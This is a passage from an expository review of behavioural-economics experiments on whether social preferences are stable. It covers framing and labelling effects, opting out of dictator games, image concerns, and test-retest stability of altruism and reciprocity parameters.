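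He also has experimental evidence that ideas of fairness can follow behaviour. He and his colleagues had groups of people practise a bargaining game against robots programmed to settle on one of four divisions, and then play thirty rounds among themselves. Different groups reached different equilibria. When asked afterwards what was fair, people tended to name the division their group had settled on.

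This result fits poorly with models that build one standard of fairness into everyone's preferences, such as Fehr and Schmidt's. It fits Krupka and Weber's approach much better. If each group had rated the possible divisions, the ratings would presumably have differed too, and a stable *φ* with a different *N* for each group could describe all the groups.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso agree with Binmore that norms are a group's solutions to particular strategic problems, and that economists shouldn't confuse them with fixed social preferences. But they think people follow these solutions partly because they prefer to, as long as they expect others to follow them and to think that people should. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov reply that there are two kinds of norm. The first are social regularities, many of which are equilibria of repeated games, as Binmore holds, and some of which are harmful. The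 second are people's views about what ought to happen, which they use to criticise customs such as child marriage. If a norm were only the equilibrium that a society had reached, it would be hard to explain how its members could think it wrong.

A habit-based account also has to explain why responders treat the same $2 offer differently depending on what else the proposer could have offered. A habit could depend on those alternatives, but describing it would then take nearly as much detail as the reciprocity models, and a modeller would still need that description to predict the next choice.

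Binmore's argument is stronger against the image term. Being seen to return a favour may be worth $10 to the trustee only because people who hear about it will trust him later. In that case the $10 is expected income, and it should disappear if he will never meet the observers or anyone they know. If he values their good opinion for its own sake, the $10 should remain even then.

To test whether people cooperate because of the norm term or out of habit, an experiment would have to give them enough experience with one-shot games for the habit to wear off, while keeping them convinced that everyone else was still cooperating. Otherwise a decline in cooperation would fit either explanation, because players in López-Pérez's model also stop following a norm once they see others breaking it.

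## Experiments that change the wording or the options

Suppose an experimenter runs Camerer's prisoner's dilemma under two names, and people cooperate more under one of them. The guilt-prone player from the earlier table could behave this way without any change in her preferences. She cooperates when she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, so a name that raises her estimate from 40 to 60 per cent would change her choice. A player with a norm term might respond because the name leads her to think that people ought to cooperate in this kind of game. Or the name could change the utility function itself, say by making her feel $3 worth of guilt about defecting against a cooperator instead of $1. Preferences change only in the last explanation, but all three predict more cooperation, so the experimenter needs a design in which their predictions differ.

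### The name of the game

Liberman, Samuels and Ross had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma seven times, and called it either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher when it was called the "Community Game", according to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2023), which reviews experiments of this kind. The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate, and people who tried to forecast the players' behaviour expected the name to matter much less than it did.

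The experiment had only 48 participants, however, and later experiments mostly found smaller effects. Three of them also compared a community name with a financial one in a two-player dilemma. Cooperation under the community name was 18.5 points higher among 448 people, 10.7 points higher among 204, and 8.9 points lower among 52. The effects were generally weaker in public-goods games with larger groups. The name probably matters in two-player games, but perhaps half as much as the original result suggests.

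Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) ran the experiment with 448 people, reported in *Social framing effects*, to find out why the game's name matters. In one version, only one of the two players controlled her own action. If the name "Community Game" gave people a desire to cooperate, she should have felt that desire whether or not her partner was free to choose. But if the name worked by changing what she expected her partner to choose, it should have had no effect when the partner had no choice. The name's effect disappeared in this version, and also when the players moved in turn, so that the second mover already knew what the first had done.

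This is good evidence against a simple taste for cooperating that the name triggers, but weaker evidence against a change of norm. In López-Pérez's model, a player loses no utility by breaking a norm that nobody else follows, and a partner who can't choose can't meaningfully follow one. The second movers provide a better test. If the name had persuaded them that cooperation was the norm, they should have cooperated more often in the Community Game after the first mover cooperated, and they didn't. The norm explanation would hold only if seeing someone cooperate were such a strong cue that the name added nothing.

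Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), in *Do people care about social context?*, used dictator games, in which the other player makes no choice. A dictator doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do, so the game's name can affect her only through her preferences, broadly defined to include her concern for norms. In three large experiments, the framing made no difference to what dictators gave.

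Wording does affect ultimatum games, though. *An embarrassment of riches* (Bicchieri and Zhang, 2012) cites evidence that people keep more when the experimenter presents the game as a market exchange, and share more when it is about dividing money fairly. The paper takes this to show that different contexts elicit different motives. But a purely selfish proposer would also offer less in a "market" if she thought responders there would accept less. Beliefs about what responders will accept seem the likelier explanation, because framing had no effect in Dreber and colleagues' experiments on dictators, whose offers can't be rejected.

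*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* reports a 2020 experiment with a repeated dilemma in which some players moved before others. Players contributed more when it was called the Wall Street Game than when it was called the Community Game, the reverse of the usual result. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. That fits the belief explanation, but controlling for beliefs statistically is less convincing than removing their influence by design. People who intend to contribute tend to assume that others will too, so if the name had changed players' preferences, it would also have changed their stated beliefs, and controlling for those beliefs would have hidden the change in preferences.

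The reversal suggests that the name "Wall Street" changes what people expect of others, since those expectations could easily differ from place to place. It is hard to see why the name would make people more generous in one laboratory and more selfish in another if it acted directly on their tastes. *The Janus Face of Cooperation* (Walkowitz and Goerg, 2007) also found that the effect of wording depended on who was playing. Participants saw the same dilemma described in terms of either the benefits of cooperating or the harm of not cooperating. Palestinian participants cooperated substantially more when the description stressed the benefits, while the wording made no difference to Israeli participants.

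Bernold and colleagues measured both preferences and beliefs in 188 people in Zurich, who played four-person public-goods games called the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or just the Game. Before playing, each participant made fifteen choices about dividing money with a stranger, which showed how much weight they put on the stranger's payoff. The name had almost no effect on that weight. It also didn't change contributions when the game was played once. Under all four names, average contributions were between 10.5 and 11.9 of a possible 20 points, and participants expected about 11 from others.

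A gap appeared when people then played ten rounds in groups that changed each time. Contributions averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game, while expectations averaged 11.9 and 9.0. Neither differed significantly in the first round, so the name doesn't seem to have changed anyone's generosity at the outset. The gap was largest among people who had put a high weight on the stranger's payoff. By the last round, these people were contributing 67 per cent of their points in the Community Game, but only 28.5 per cent in the Wall Street Game.

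Bernold and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the overall gap, but this overstates the evidence. The 48 people who played under each name played in two sessions and mixed with one another every round, so there were only two independent observations per name. A few early free-riders in one Wall Street session could have discouraged everyone else there and produced much of the difference.

### Labels on the options

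Experimenters can also relabel the actions while keeping the game's name the same. Capraro and colleagues describe an ultimatum experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which responders turned down offers more often when the option was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". The label changed people's views about whether turning down the offer was morally right. It can't have changed what responders expected the proposer to do, because they move last and know the offer.

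A norm term can account for this with stable preferences. Suppose the responder's utility is again *x* + *φN*, with *φ* = 5, and accepting has an *N* of 0, so accepting a $2 offer gives her a utility of 2. If "rejecting" the offer has an *N* of 0.5, it gives her 2.5 and she rejects. If "reducing the proposer's payoff" has an *N* of 0.2, it gives her only 1 and she accepts. The reciprocity models in the previous section predict the same choice under both labels, because the proposer has been equally unkind in both cases.

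But someone who has just rejected an offer has a reason to say that rejecting it was right, so moral judgments from people who never play would be better evidence for this explanation.

Capraro and Rand tested how labels affect choices in a *trade-off game*, where one person chooses between two ways to pay herself and two others. One option pays all three the same, and the other is unequal but has a larger total. More people chose the larger total when the experimenters labelled it "more generous" and the equal option "less generous". More people chose the equal option when the experimenters labelled it "more fair" and the other "less fair". Tappin and Capraro found the same thing.

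Nobody else makes a decision in this game, so beliefs about what others will do can't explain the result. People may have two moral concerns, generosity and fairness, and the label may determine which one they apply. But in both versions they moved towards the option the experimenter had praised, so they could have been trying to please the experimenter, or to avoid picking something called "less fair". The experiment can't separate these motives from a change in which concern they apply.

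Label effects are even harder to interpret in the prisoner's dilemma. Mieth, Buchner and Bell found that cooperation rates depended on whether the options were labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or "A" and "B". A player might respond to the labels because she dislikes cheating or because she expects her partner to dislike it.

Some of the evidence on moral wording has failed to replicate. In one variant of the dictator game, the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. Krupka and Weber, among others, found that this version left recipients with more money and shifted views of what was appropriate in the same direction. According to Capraro and colleagues, four other experiments did not reproduce the effect on giving. They still conclude that morally loaded instructions can change how much dictators give. This is compatible with Dreber and colleagues' null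 results if wording has an effect only when it bears on what is right, rather than just naming a setting. In 2026, Parsons and colleagues collected new data and could not replicate the claim they examined from Banerjee's (2016) study of moral frames and social norms, *On the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game*.

Framing can affect choices even when there is no other player and no obvious norm. Experimenters studying risky choice often describe the sure option only partly. For instance, "200 of 600 people will be saved" doesn't mention the 400 who won't be. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found that such differences in description explained part of the gap between gain and loss frames. Some of the gap remained with complete descriptions, but only 97 people saw those. DeKay repeated the experiment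 in 2026 with 1,697 people, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions, and the gap remained.

Beliefs about other players can't explain that result. A fixed utility function might still fit it, as with Tversky and Kahneman's gambles, if the wording changes the point from which people measure gains and losses.

### Adding an option to take money

The same idea may explain why adding an option that few people use can change the most common choice. List gave each dictator $10 and each recipient $5. When dictators could give away up to $5, about 70 per cent gave something, most commonly $2.50. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, only 20 per cent did so, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice.

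No outcome-based function can explain this pattern. Suppose a dictator cares only about final payoffs and prefers $7.50 each to giving nothing, which leaves her with $10 and the recipient with $5. The new option lets her take $1, leaving her with $11 and the recipient with $4. She might prefer that, but she wouldn't switch to giving nothing, because $7.50 each is still available. Adding an option to take should therefore never raise the share of dictators who give exactly nothing. Sen's dinner guest violated the same requirement.

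The experiments were fairly small. List's three versions had 120 participants in all, and a similar experiment by Bardsley had 180 across six versions, with each person making one choice. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2022), in *Fairness-based altruism*, note that the drop in the share of people who gave was not always statistically significant. But Korenok and colleagues later had 106 people make nine choices each and confirmed the pattern.

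Breitmoser and Vorjohann propose a utility function in which the dictator compares each person's payoff with a *reference point*, roughly what that person could reasonably expect:

*U* = *v*(*x*₁ − *r*₁) + *α* *v*(*x*₂ − *r*₂).

Here *x*₁ and *r*₁ are the dictator's own payoff and reference point, *x*₂ and *r*₂ are the recipient's, and *α* is the weight she puts on the recipient, between 0 and 1. As in prospect theory, *v* changes less with each further dollar above or below the reference point, and losses count for more than gains. Breitmoser and Vorjohann derive this form from general assumptions about choice, mainly that people ignore income they will receive no matter what they choose and that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change their preferences.

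A fixed rule determines the reference points from the menu. Each person's reference point is the least they could end up with plus a share of the money that could change hands. The table applies the rule to List's experiment for a dictator who thinks each person is entitled to half of that money.

| Most the dictator can take | Least she could end up with | Least the recipient could end up with | Money that can change hands | Her reference point | Recipient's reference point | Gift that satisfies both |
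|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| $1 | $5 | $4 | $6 | $8 | $7 | $2 |
| $5 | $5 | $0 | $10 | $10 | $5 | $0 |

Her idea of what each person is entitled to doesn't change, but she gives less because the recipient was never sure of keeping the whole $5.

The shape of *v* can also turn a giver into a taker. Suppose the reference points stay at $8 for the dictator and $6 for the recipient, *v* is the square root of a gain and minus twice the square root of a loss, and *α* is 0.3. Giving $1 leaves $9 and $6, which is worth √1 + 0 = 1.00 to the dictator. Taking $1 leaves $11 and $4, which is worth √3 − 0.6 × √2 = 0.88, so she would rather give $1 than take $1. But taking all $5 is worth √7 − 0.6 × √6 = 1.18, more than either. In her eyes, the first dollars she takes hurt the recipient more than later ones do, so if she takes anything, she may as well take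 everything. List found that people who took from the recipient did tend to take as much as they could.

The model explains the $1 version less well. For the entitlements that Breitmoser and Vorjohann treat as normal, adding an option to take $1 can lower a dictator's gift by at most $1, unless she switches to taking. Someone who would have given $2.50 should therefore give at least $1.50 or take the dollar. If the peak in gifts at $2.50 moved to zero because the same sort of people now gave nothing, some other factor must have caused the change.

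A norm might be a better explanation, but these experiments can't easily distinguish the two. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory, the most appropriate gift lies in the middle of the available options, which also gives $2.50, $2 and $0 for the three versions in the table. Breitmoser and Vorjohann find that people's ratings of appropriateness closely track the worse-off person's welfare, as calculated in their own model. Dictators might also read the option to take as a hint that the experimenter doesn't expect generosity. Their beliefs about what the recipient or the experimenter expects may matter, even though nobody else makes a choice for them to predict.

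The model's strength is how well it predicts new data. Breitmoser and Vorjohann collected data from nine experiments, including List's and Bardsley's, with 981 people and about 6,500 decisions. They estimated the parameters on one type of game and used them to predict behaviour in others. Their function predicted better than a standard altruism function, which depends only on payoffs, in all twelve combinations they tried, and significantly better in nine. Adding inequality aversion to the standard function made its predictions significantly better in two combinations and significantly worse in four. A function with separate terms for pleasure from giving and discomfort from taking fitted the original data better overall but predicted new data worse.

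For these tests, however, Breitmoser and Vorjohann used simpler reference points that depend only on how much money each person starts with. Adding an option to take doesn't change these reference points. The predictions therefore support the use of reference points in general, but not the particular shift that would explain smaller gifts in List's experiment. They also report that other formulas did about equally well, so the data may not show which one is right.

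The wording of the instructions also mattered. Some experimenters told dictators that "a number of tokens is to be divided", while others said that the money belonged to one player or the other. To allow for this, Breitmoser and Vorjohann let the strength of people's entitlements vary between experiments. Reference points had reduced their measure of total prediction error from 27,404 to 26,674, and this adjustment reduced it further to 25,740. The comparison slightly favors the adjustment, because they fitted it to the data it was supposed to predict. Still, the result suggests that altruism may be fairly stable across these games, while ideas about who is entitled to what depend on how the experimenter describes the money.

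### Asking for a choice or for a plan

The way an experimenter asks for a decision can change the decision. In the *strategy method*, each player says what she would do in response to every possible choice by the other player. Researchers who study reciprocity like this method because it seems to remove beliefs from the problem. If a player expects her partner to give €4, her plan for that case should match what she does when she chooses without knowing how much her partner gave.

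In an online experiment in Germany, 1,088 people each had €10 and could send any part of it to a partner, who would receive double. They stated how much they expected the partner to send, chose an amount to send, and then planned how much they would send for each amount the partner might send. On average they sent €5.94, but their plans implied €4.72 given what they expected.

The gap came mainly from people who said they would give more if their partner gave more, but who expected their partner to give half or less. Many of them moved towards sending €5 when asked for a single choice, but stayed closer to matching their partner when asked for a plan. Those who expected more than half from their partner gave nearly the same answer both ways, and the 57 people who planned never to send anything hardly changed their behaviour.

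A separate group then rated how appropriate each amount was, using Krupka and Weber's method. The analysis covered the 148 raters who expected people to send half or less. For a single choice, they rated sending €5 as the most appropriate, even if they expected the partner to send less. For responses to a known amount, they rated matching that amount as the most appropriate. The two questions seem to have made raters think of different norms, equal sharing for the single choice and reciprocity for the responses.

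This is the clearest evidence in the section for a change of norm. It compares two answers from the same person at the same stated belief, so a difference in expectations can't easily explain the result. The belief measure was imprecise, because people gave ranges averaging more than €5 wide and the analysis used the midpoint. But simple measurement error should have made people with low expectations look more generous than their plans and people with high expectations look less generous, and only the first pattern appeared.

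The order of the questions is a bigger concern. Everybody made the single choice first, so some people may have become less generous because they had thought about the game for longer. The ratings are evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because the raters didn't play the game, but reversing the order for half the players would have been a better check.

If the norm does change, an economist who estimates preferences from plans alone will overestimate reciprocity and underestimate both the attraction of equal sharing and how much people give when they must choose without knowing what others have done. The change could also help explain why Bernold and colleagues found that the name of the game made little difference to people's plans, since asking for a response to each possible contribution may draw attention to reciprocity whatever the game is called. A function with a separately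 measured *N* for each type of question might fit both sets of answers with the same *φ*, but we can't tell from the German experiment, because one group of people rated the amounts and another group sent them.

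## Experiments that change who can see the choice

Experimenters look for real people like the woman who returns the dollar only when the stranger will find out. They do this by holding the payoffs fixed and varying what others can learn from a choice.

### Paying to leave

Regner's experiment couldn't show any one person switching. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) came closer to showing this in *What you don't know won't hurt me*. They gave 40 students $10 each to divide with an anonymous student who had come for an unrelated task and didn't yet know about the game. Once the dictators had chosen a division, the experimenters unexpectedly offered them $9 to leave, in which case the other student would get nothing and never hear about the game. Eleven accepted.

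Leaving is dominated in money, and no sensible outcome-based utility function ranks it above both keeping $10 and keeping $9 while giving $1. But suppose keeping everything openly feels as bad to a dictator as losing *s* dollars, so that it is worth 10 − *s* dollars to her. Whether she had planned to give half or nothing, her plan was at least as good to her as keeping everything openly, yet she gave it up for $9, so *s* must be more than $1.

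She might also have left because the decision was unpleasant, or because the experimenters seemed to want someone to take the offer. Dana and colleagues tested these explanations with 45 new dictators. Of the 21 who played the same game as before, nine (43 per cent) left. The other 24 played a private version, in which any gift reached the recipient as an unexplained extra payment for the earlier task. Only one of them (4 per cent) left. The groups are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

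The private version also helps assess Ellingsen and Mohlin's point that people may leave a game to escape a duty. A dictator who would feel guilty about keeping the money regardless of who knew had the same reason to leave the private game as the ordinary one. Hardly anyone left the private game, so the recipient's knowledge must have mattered.

Dana and colleagues suggest that dictators lose utility when they give less than they think the recipient expects. That fits the dictators who left well, but not most of those who gave. Anyone who gives more than $1 only to meet expectations should prefer to leave with $9. Yet of the 43 dictators who planned to give something in the two ordinary games, 26 stayed and gave about $3.60 on average. In the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something to a person who expected nothing.

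Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) let dictators leave the game for free, keeping the full $10. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, te Velde and Weber, 2014) reports results for this design from 91 pairs at Berkeley. When dictators had to play, 64 per cent shared something and the average gift was $2.00. When they could leave, half of them did, only 39 per cent shared, and the average gift fell to $1.21. These figures match the Berkeley results in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share data and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

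People avoid requests outside the laboratory too. In a 1973 experiment by Gaertner, a caller whose voice suggested that he was African American told white Americans that he had spent his last dime on a wrong number and needed someone to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he made it.

### Choosing not to know

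A person can also stay and avoid finding out what her choice does. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, tested this by letting a dictator choose between $6 and $5 for herself. In the ordinary version, the recipient got $1 if she took $6 and $5 if she took $5. According to Fehr and Charness, 74 per cent took the $5. In another version, there was an even chance that the recipient's two payoffs were swapped, and the dictator could find out by clicking a button at no cost. When the payoffs were not swapped, so that taking $6 did hurt the recipient, half the dictators didn't click, and all of those took the $6. Only 37.5 per cent of all the dictators in this situation took the $5.

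The usual explanation is that not clicking protects a dictator's self-image, because she can tell herself that she may have done no harm. But 75 per cent of those who clicked chose fairly, almost exactly the same share as in the ordinary version. If the less generous people had been the ones avoiding the knowledge, those who clicked should have been fairer than average. The groups were too small for this to be strong evidence, but it suggests that some people didn't bother to click.

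Later work supports that suspicion. Fehr and Charness cite a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, covering about 6,500 people, in which hiding the recipient's payoff lowered the share of fair choices from 57 to 41.4 per cent, less than half the original drop. Exley and Kessler ran six studies with about 6,400 people. In one condition, the dictator divided money between two other people, so she couldn't look selfish, even to herself, yet only 14 to 34 per cent of the avoidance of information disappeared. Much of the rest came from reluctance to favour one person over another, fear of bad news, and inattention, confusion or laziness. If the same fractions apply to the drop in the meta-analysis, self-image accounts for only two to five percentage points of it.

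Grossman found that the default strongly affects whether people stay ignorant of the payoffs. About 45 per cent stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and 3 per cent when they had to click to stay ignorant. Fehr and Charness take this as a sign that ignorance driven by self-image isn't robust. But a self-image theory could equally predict this result, because someone who actively refuses to learn the payoffs can hardly pretend that she forgot to ask. Exley and Kessler's comparison is better evidence against a large self-image effect.

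### Hiding behind chance

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, gave dictators a way to hide selfish choices. Each dictator divided $20, but with a known probability a random device overrode her choice and gave the recipient a fixed amount, $0 in one version and $1 in the other. At the end, everyone present learnt who had been paired with whom and how much each person got, but not whether the dictator or the device had decided.

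When the device never intervened, 57 per cent of dictators split equally in the $0 version and 69 per cent in the $1 version. The two versions are the same game in that case, so the gap indicates roughly how noisy the figures are. When the device intervened half the time, equal splits fell to 28 per cent in the $0 version and just under 40 per cent in the $1 version.

The selfish choices provide the best evidence of an image term in any of these experiments. In the $0 version, 72 per cent of dictators gave nothing, while in the $1 version about 45 per cent gave exactly $1. Someone who cared only about money would have kept that dollar, and neither altruism nor a private norm explains why so many dictators gave the same amount as the device. A dictator who gives $1 gives up a dollar for an outcome that others might blame on the device.

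The device protected dictators from blame for the act much better than from conclusions about their character, which people care about in signalling models. Suppose an observer in the $0 version knew how common each choice was and saw a recipient get nothing. Recipients get nothing 86 per cent of the time, because the device causes it in 50 per cent of cases and the dictator in another 0.5 × 72 = 36 per cent. The chance that the dictator caused it is therefore 36/86, or 42 per cent, but the chance that she *would* have given nothing if the choice had been hers is 72/86, or 84 per cent. Dictators may have hidden anyway because they expected observers to reason less carefully, expected fewer others to hide, or simply minded being blamed.

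The design doesn't isolate the private motive either. The device never produces an equal split, so a dictator who splits equally still gets public credit for it. Some of the 28 per cent may have wanted that credit.

### Repaying a favour when one could slip away

Most theories of reciprocity don't include an audience. Malmendier and colleagues tested whether they should by adding a favour to the dictator game. First, the future recipient had $2 and could give the future dictator $1 or nothing. Neither knew that a $10 game would follow with the roles reversed, so the dollar can't have been a bribe. Some dictators then had to play, while others could leave with the full $10 without their partner learning of the second game. The experiment had 192 pairs, plus 91 that played without the first stage.

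| What the partner did first | Average gift if dictators had to play | Average gift if they could leave | Share who left | Share who stayed and gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first stage | $2.00 | $1.21 | 50% | 11% |
| Gave $1 | $2.39 | $1.71 | 32% | 3% |
| Gave nothing | $0.70 | $0.31 | 59% | 20% |

The option to leave lowered gifts by 29 per cent even when the partner had done the dictator a favour. No theory based only on outcomes, the partner's character or the partner's intentions predicts this, because someone who gives only for those reasons has no reason to leave. But the effect of the favour didn't shrink when people could leave. The favour raised the average gift by 39 cents among those who had to play and by 50 cents among those who didn't. The 39-cent increase was not statistically significant, so a $1 favour brought little in return even when dictators had to play.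 Being refused the dollar had a much larger effect.

Four motives could lead someone to repay a favour when others can see the choice, but they lead to different choices in other situations. Each motive in the table is assumed to be strong enough to outweigh the money.

| Motive | Has to choose, partner will know | Has to choose, partner will never know | Can leave without the partner knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
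| Wants to repay | Repays | Repays | Stays and repays |
| Wants credit for repaying | Repays | Keeps the money | Stays and repays |
| Dislikes being seen to refuse | Repays | Keeps the money | Leaves |
| Feels guilty about refusing, seen or not | Repays | Repays | Leaves |

Malmendier and colleagues had no condition in which dictators had to choose in secret. They filled the gap with a utility function:

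*U* = *x* − (*α* + *βs*)(*x* − 5)².

Here *x* is how much of the $10 the dictator keeps, and *s* is 1 if she plays and 0 if she leaves. She loses utility as she moves away from an equal split. The weight *α* on this loss applies whether or not the partner knows, and the extra weight *β* applies only if he does.

Take a dictator with *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.15. If she has to play, she does best to keep $7.50 and give $2.50, which is worth 7.50 − 0.2 × 6.25 = 6.25. Leaving is worth 10 − 0.05 × 25 = 8.75, so she leaves if she can. Now suppose that a favour makes her want to give, raising her *α* to 0.25, while *β*, the pressure on her, stays the same. Playing means giving $3.75 and is worth 5.63, while leaving is worth 3.75, so she stays.

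When Malmendier and colleagues fitted this function to the data, letting *α* and *β* vary between people, they estimated that 31 per cent of dictators would give something to a stranger who would never find out. This rose to 52 per cent if the partner had done them a favour and fell to 16 per cent if the partner had refused to do one. Leaving out *β* made the fit much worse, raising the error measure from 289 to 380, while holding its distribution the same in all three situations raised the error only to 292. A favour therefore seems to work mainly by making people want to give, adding to an existing pressure to share.

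The 52 per cent figure deserves some caution because nobody in the experiment repaid a favour in secret. The formula assumes that an audience can make stinginess unpleasant but can't make giving pleasant, so someone who stays to get credit looks like someone who wants to repay. Malmendier and colleagues got similar results when they relaxed this assumption, but the design still can't distinguish between the two motives. Someone who leaves to escape private guilt also looks like someone responding to pressure. Dana and colleagues' private game suggests that such people are rare among dictators, but nobody in that game owed the recipient anything.

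Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, kept the money payoffs in a trust game the same and varied whether the sender could tell that the trustee had betrayed her. More trustees kept the money when she couldn't. This agrees with Regner's results but not with those of van der Weele and colleagues, whose trustees didn't use a similar excuse. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2023), in *Sorting of trustees*, let trustees opt out of the game altogether and concluded that "the good and the bad stay". Malmendier and colleagues' function allows for the same pattern, since people with a high *α* want to give, people with a low *β* don't mind refusing, and those in between have the most to gain by leaving.

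### Whose opinion matters

Li and Cox explain their result by the trustee's concern for the sender, who would suffer from knowing that someone had betrayed her. Neither a norm term nor an image term captures this concern. It could also explain why dictators pay to keep recipients from learning of the choice, since someone who never hears of the $10 can't be disappointed. An experiment could separate concern for the recipient's feelings from concern for image by letting an uninvolved stranger learn of the choice while the recipient does not. Dictators should still mind if they care about their image, but not if they care only about the recipient's feelings.

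Hiding choices from the experimenter is harder. Even in the private game, dictators handed their decisions to researchers. In *double-blind* experiments, researchers can't link a choice to a person, and in the best-known of these, by Hoffman and colleagues, giving fell. Franzen and Pointner also found less sharing when they used a randomised procedure to conceal choices from the experimenter. Fehr and Charness, however, cite experiments on dictator, ultimatum and trust games in which this kind of anonymity had small and statistically insignificant effects. People may be more generous in the laboratory because the experimenter can see their choices, but this probably doesn't explain most of their generosity.

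A double-blind game hides a choice from everyone except the person making it, so any generosity that remains could reflect a norm, altruism or self-image. Exley and Kessler's method addresses this by changing what the choice implies about the chooser instead of who sees it. Their results give little reason to think that self-image is the main motive, although they studied information avoidance rather than returned favours.

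### How large the image term is

Image effects are largest when people know who is watching. Rege and Telle had people put money for a public good into envelopes. People contributed 34 per cent of their money when the envelopes stayed sealed, and 68 per cent when each person had to open the envelope in front of the group and write the amount on a blackboard. Ariely, Bracha and Meier had people press keys to earn donations for the Red Cross, and they worked much harder in public. Paying them as well weakened the effect of being watched, as an image theory predicts, because onlookers could attribute the effort to the pay. Some participants in such experiments may expect to meet again, so part of the effect could come from the expected income that Binmore has in mind.

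With an anonymous partner, the effects are smaller and less certain. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, dictators planned to give $2.67 on average when the recipient would know about the game and $1.79 when he wouldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, used a double-blind game in which recipients didn't know they were part of an experiment. Malmendier and colleagues report that dictators in this game were about as generous as in a standard one.

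Fehr and Charness conclude that people care strongly about their social image, but that this concern can't easily explain generosity in anonymous experiments. That seems right for most of the generosity, but not all of it. In the ordinary games, 20 of the 61 dictators paid a dollar to stop an anonymous student from learning what they had done, so secrecy was worth more than $1 to them. Another 15 kept all $10 and let the recipient find out, so secrecy was worth no more than $1 to them. The experiment sets no limit on its value for the other 26, who gave some money and let the recipient find out.

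In anonymous games, the image term accounted for none of the money given in Koch and Normann's experiment, and for about half as much as the private motives did in Dana and colleagues' (88 cents against $1.79). In front of a known audience, it can account for about as much as the private motives, as in Rege and Telle's experiment. These private motives include altruism as well as any norm term, so the image term could be larger relative to the norm term alone.

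For punishment, the image term may be close to zero. In an experiment summarised in National Affairs' *The dark side*, both victims and bystanders often paid to punish people who had broken a norm, even though the person punished would never find out. Some of Malmendier and colleagues' dictators seemed to want their choice to be seen. When the partner had refused to share, 20 per cent turned down the chance to leave unnoticed and stayed to give him nothing, compared with 11 per cent when there had been no first stage, though that difference is too small to rely on.

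## Measuring the same people across games, years and settings

Most of the experiments in the last two sections put different people in each version. But to test whether a person's utility function is stable, researchers have to observe that person more than once.

"Stable" can mean several things, and evidence for one kind of stability is often weak evidence for another. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara put weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the payoff of someone who has less than they do. If all three weights fall by 0.1 over a year, the ranking of the three people is stable but their parameters are not. If Ann and Cara swap weights, the group's average is stable although two of its three members have changed. Behaviour can also change while everyone's weights stay the same, since Ben may stop helping when help becomes more expensive.

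### The same choices months or years later

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, gave 200 students in Zurich 117 choices between two divisions of money, and invited them back three months later to make the same choices again. Of the 174 who returned, 14 had chosen too erratically to analyse, which left 160. (Fehr and Charness give the sample as 196.)

In a third of the choices, the student picked a division, as in a dictator game. In the others, the second player had first given something up or taken something away. For example, she could have kept 530 points and left the student with 550. Instead, she let him choose between two divisions: 1,050 for him and 270 for her, or 690 for him and 390 for her. If he picks the second option only after she has done him this favour, he is reciprocating. Bruhin and colleagues used such differences to estimate Charness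 and Rabin's function with two added parameters that change the weight on the other player's payoff, one after a kind act and the other after an unkind act.

The average weights hardly changed between the two sessions. Students who were ahead put a weight of 0.26 on the other player's payoff in the first session and 0.25 in the second, and those who were behind put 0.08 and then 0.10. But the extra weight after a kind act fell significantly. Fehr and Charness report that individuals' weights in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.48 for one of the two basic weights and 0.56 for the other.

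Those correlations may look low, but noise in the measurements would produce low correlations even if nobody changed. Suppose people's true weights never change and have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each session adds an unrelated error with the same standard deviation. The correlation between the sessions is then

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.5.

With four times as many choices, the standard deviation of the error would fall to about 0.1, and the correlation would rise to 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. A correlation of 0.48 could therefore reflect noisy measurement of perfectly stable preferences or precise measurement of preferences that changed a lot.

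Retesting people after a day would help separate the two. If the correlation was 0.6 after a day, when tastes have presumably not changed, and 0.48 after three months, the correlation between people's true weights would be about 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. This assumes people don't remember their earlier answers, which is more plausible with 117 choices than with one.

Sorting people into a few types also reduces the effect of noise. Bruhin and colleagues used a statistical method that finds the types in the data, and it found three, none of them purely selfish. About 40 per cent of the students were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give the other player a dollar when they were ahead and 19 cents when they were behind. About half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining tenth disliked being behind so much that they would pay 78 cents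 to take a dollar away from someone who had more.

Three months later, 76 per cent of the students were still in the same type. If students had been assigned to types at random, with the same shares each time, about 42 per cent would have stayed in the same type. The rarest type was the least stable. Only 56.5 per cent of its members at the second session had been in it at the first. Bruhin and colleagues also estimated models with two and four types, but those estimates changed significantly between sessions. They preferred three types partly for this reason, so the stability of the types partly reflects how they chose the model.

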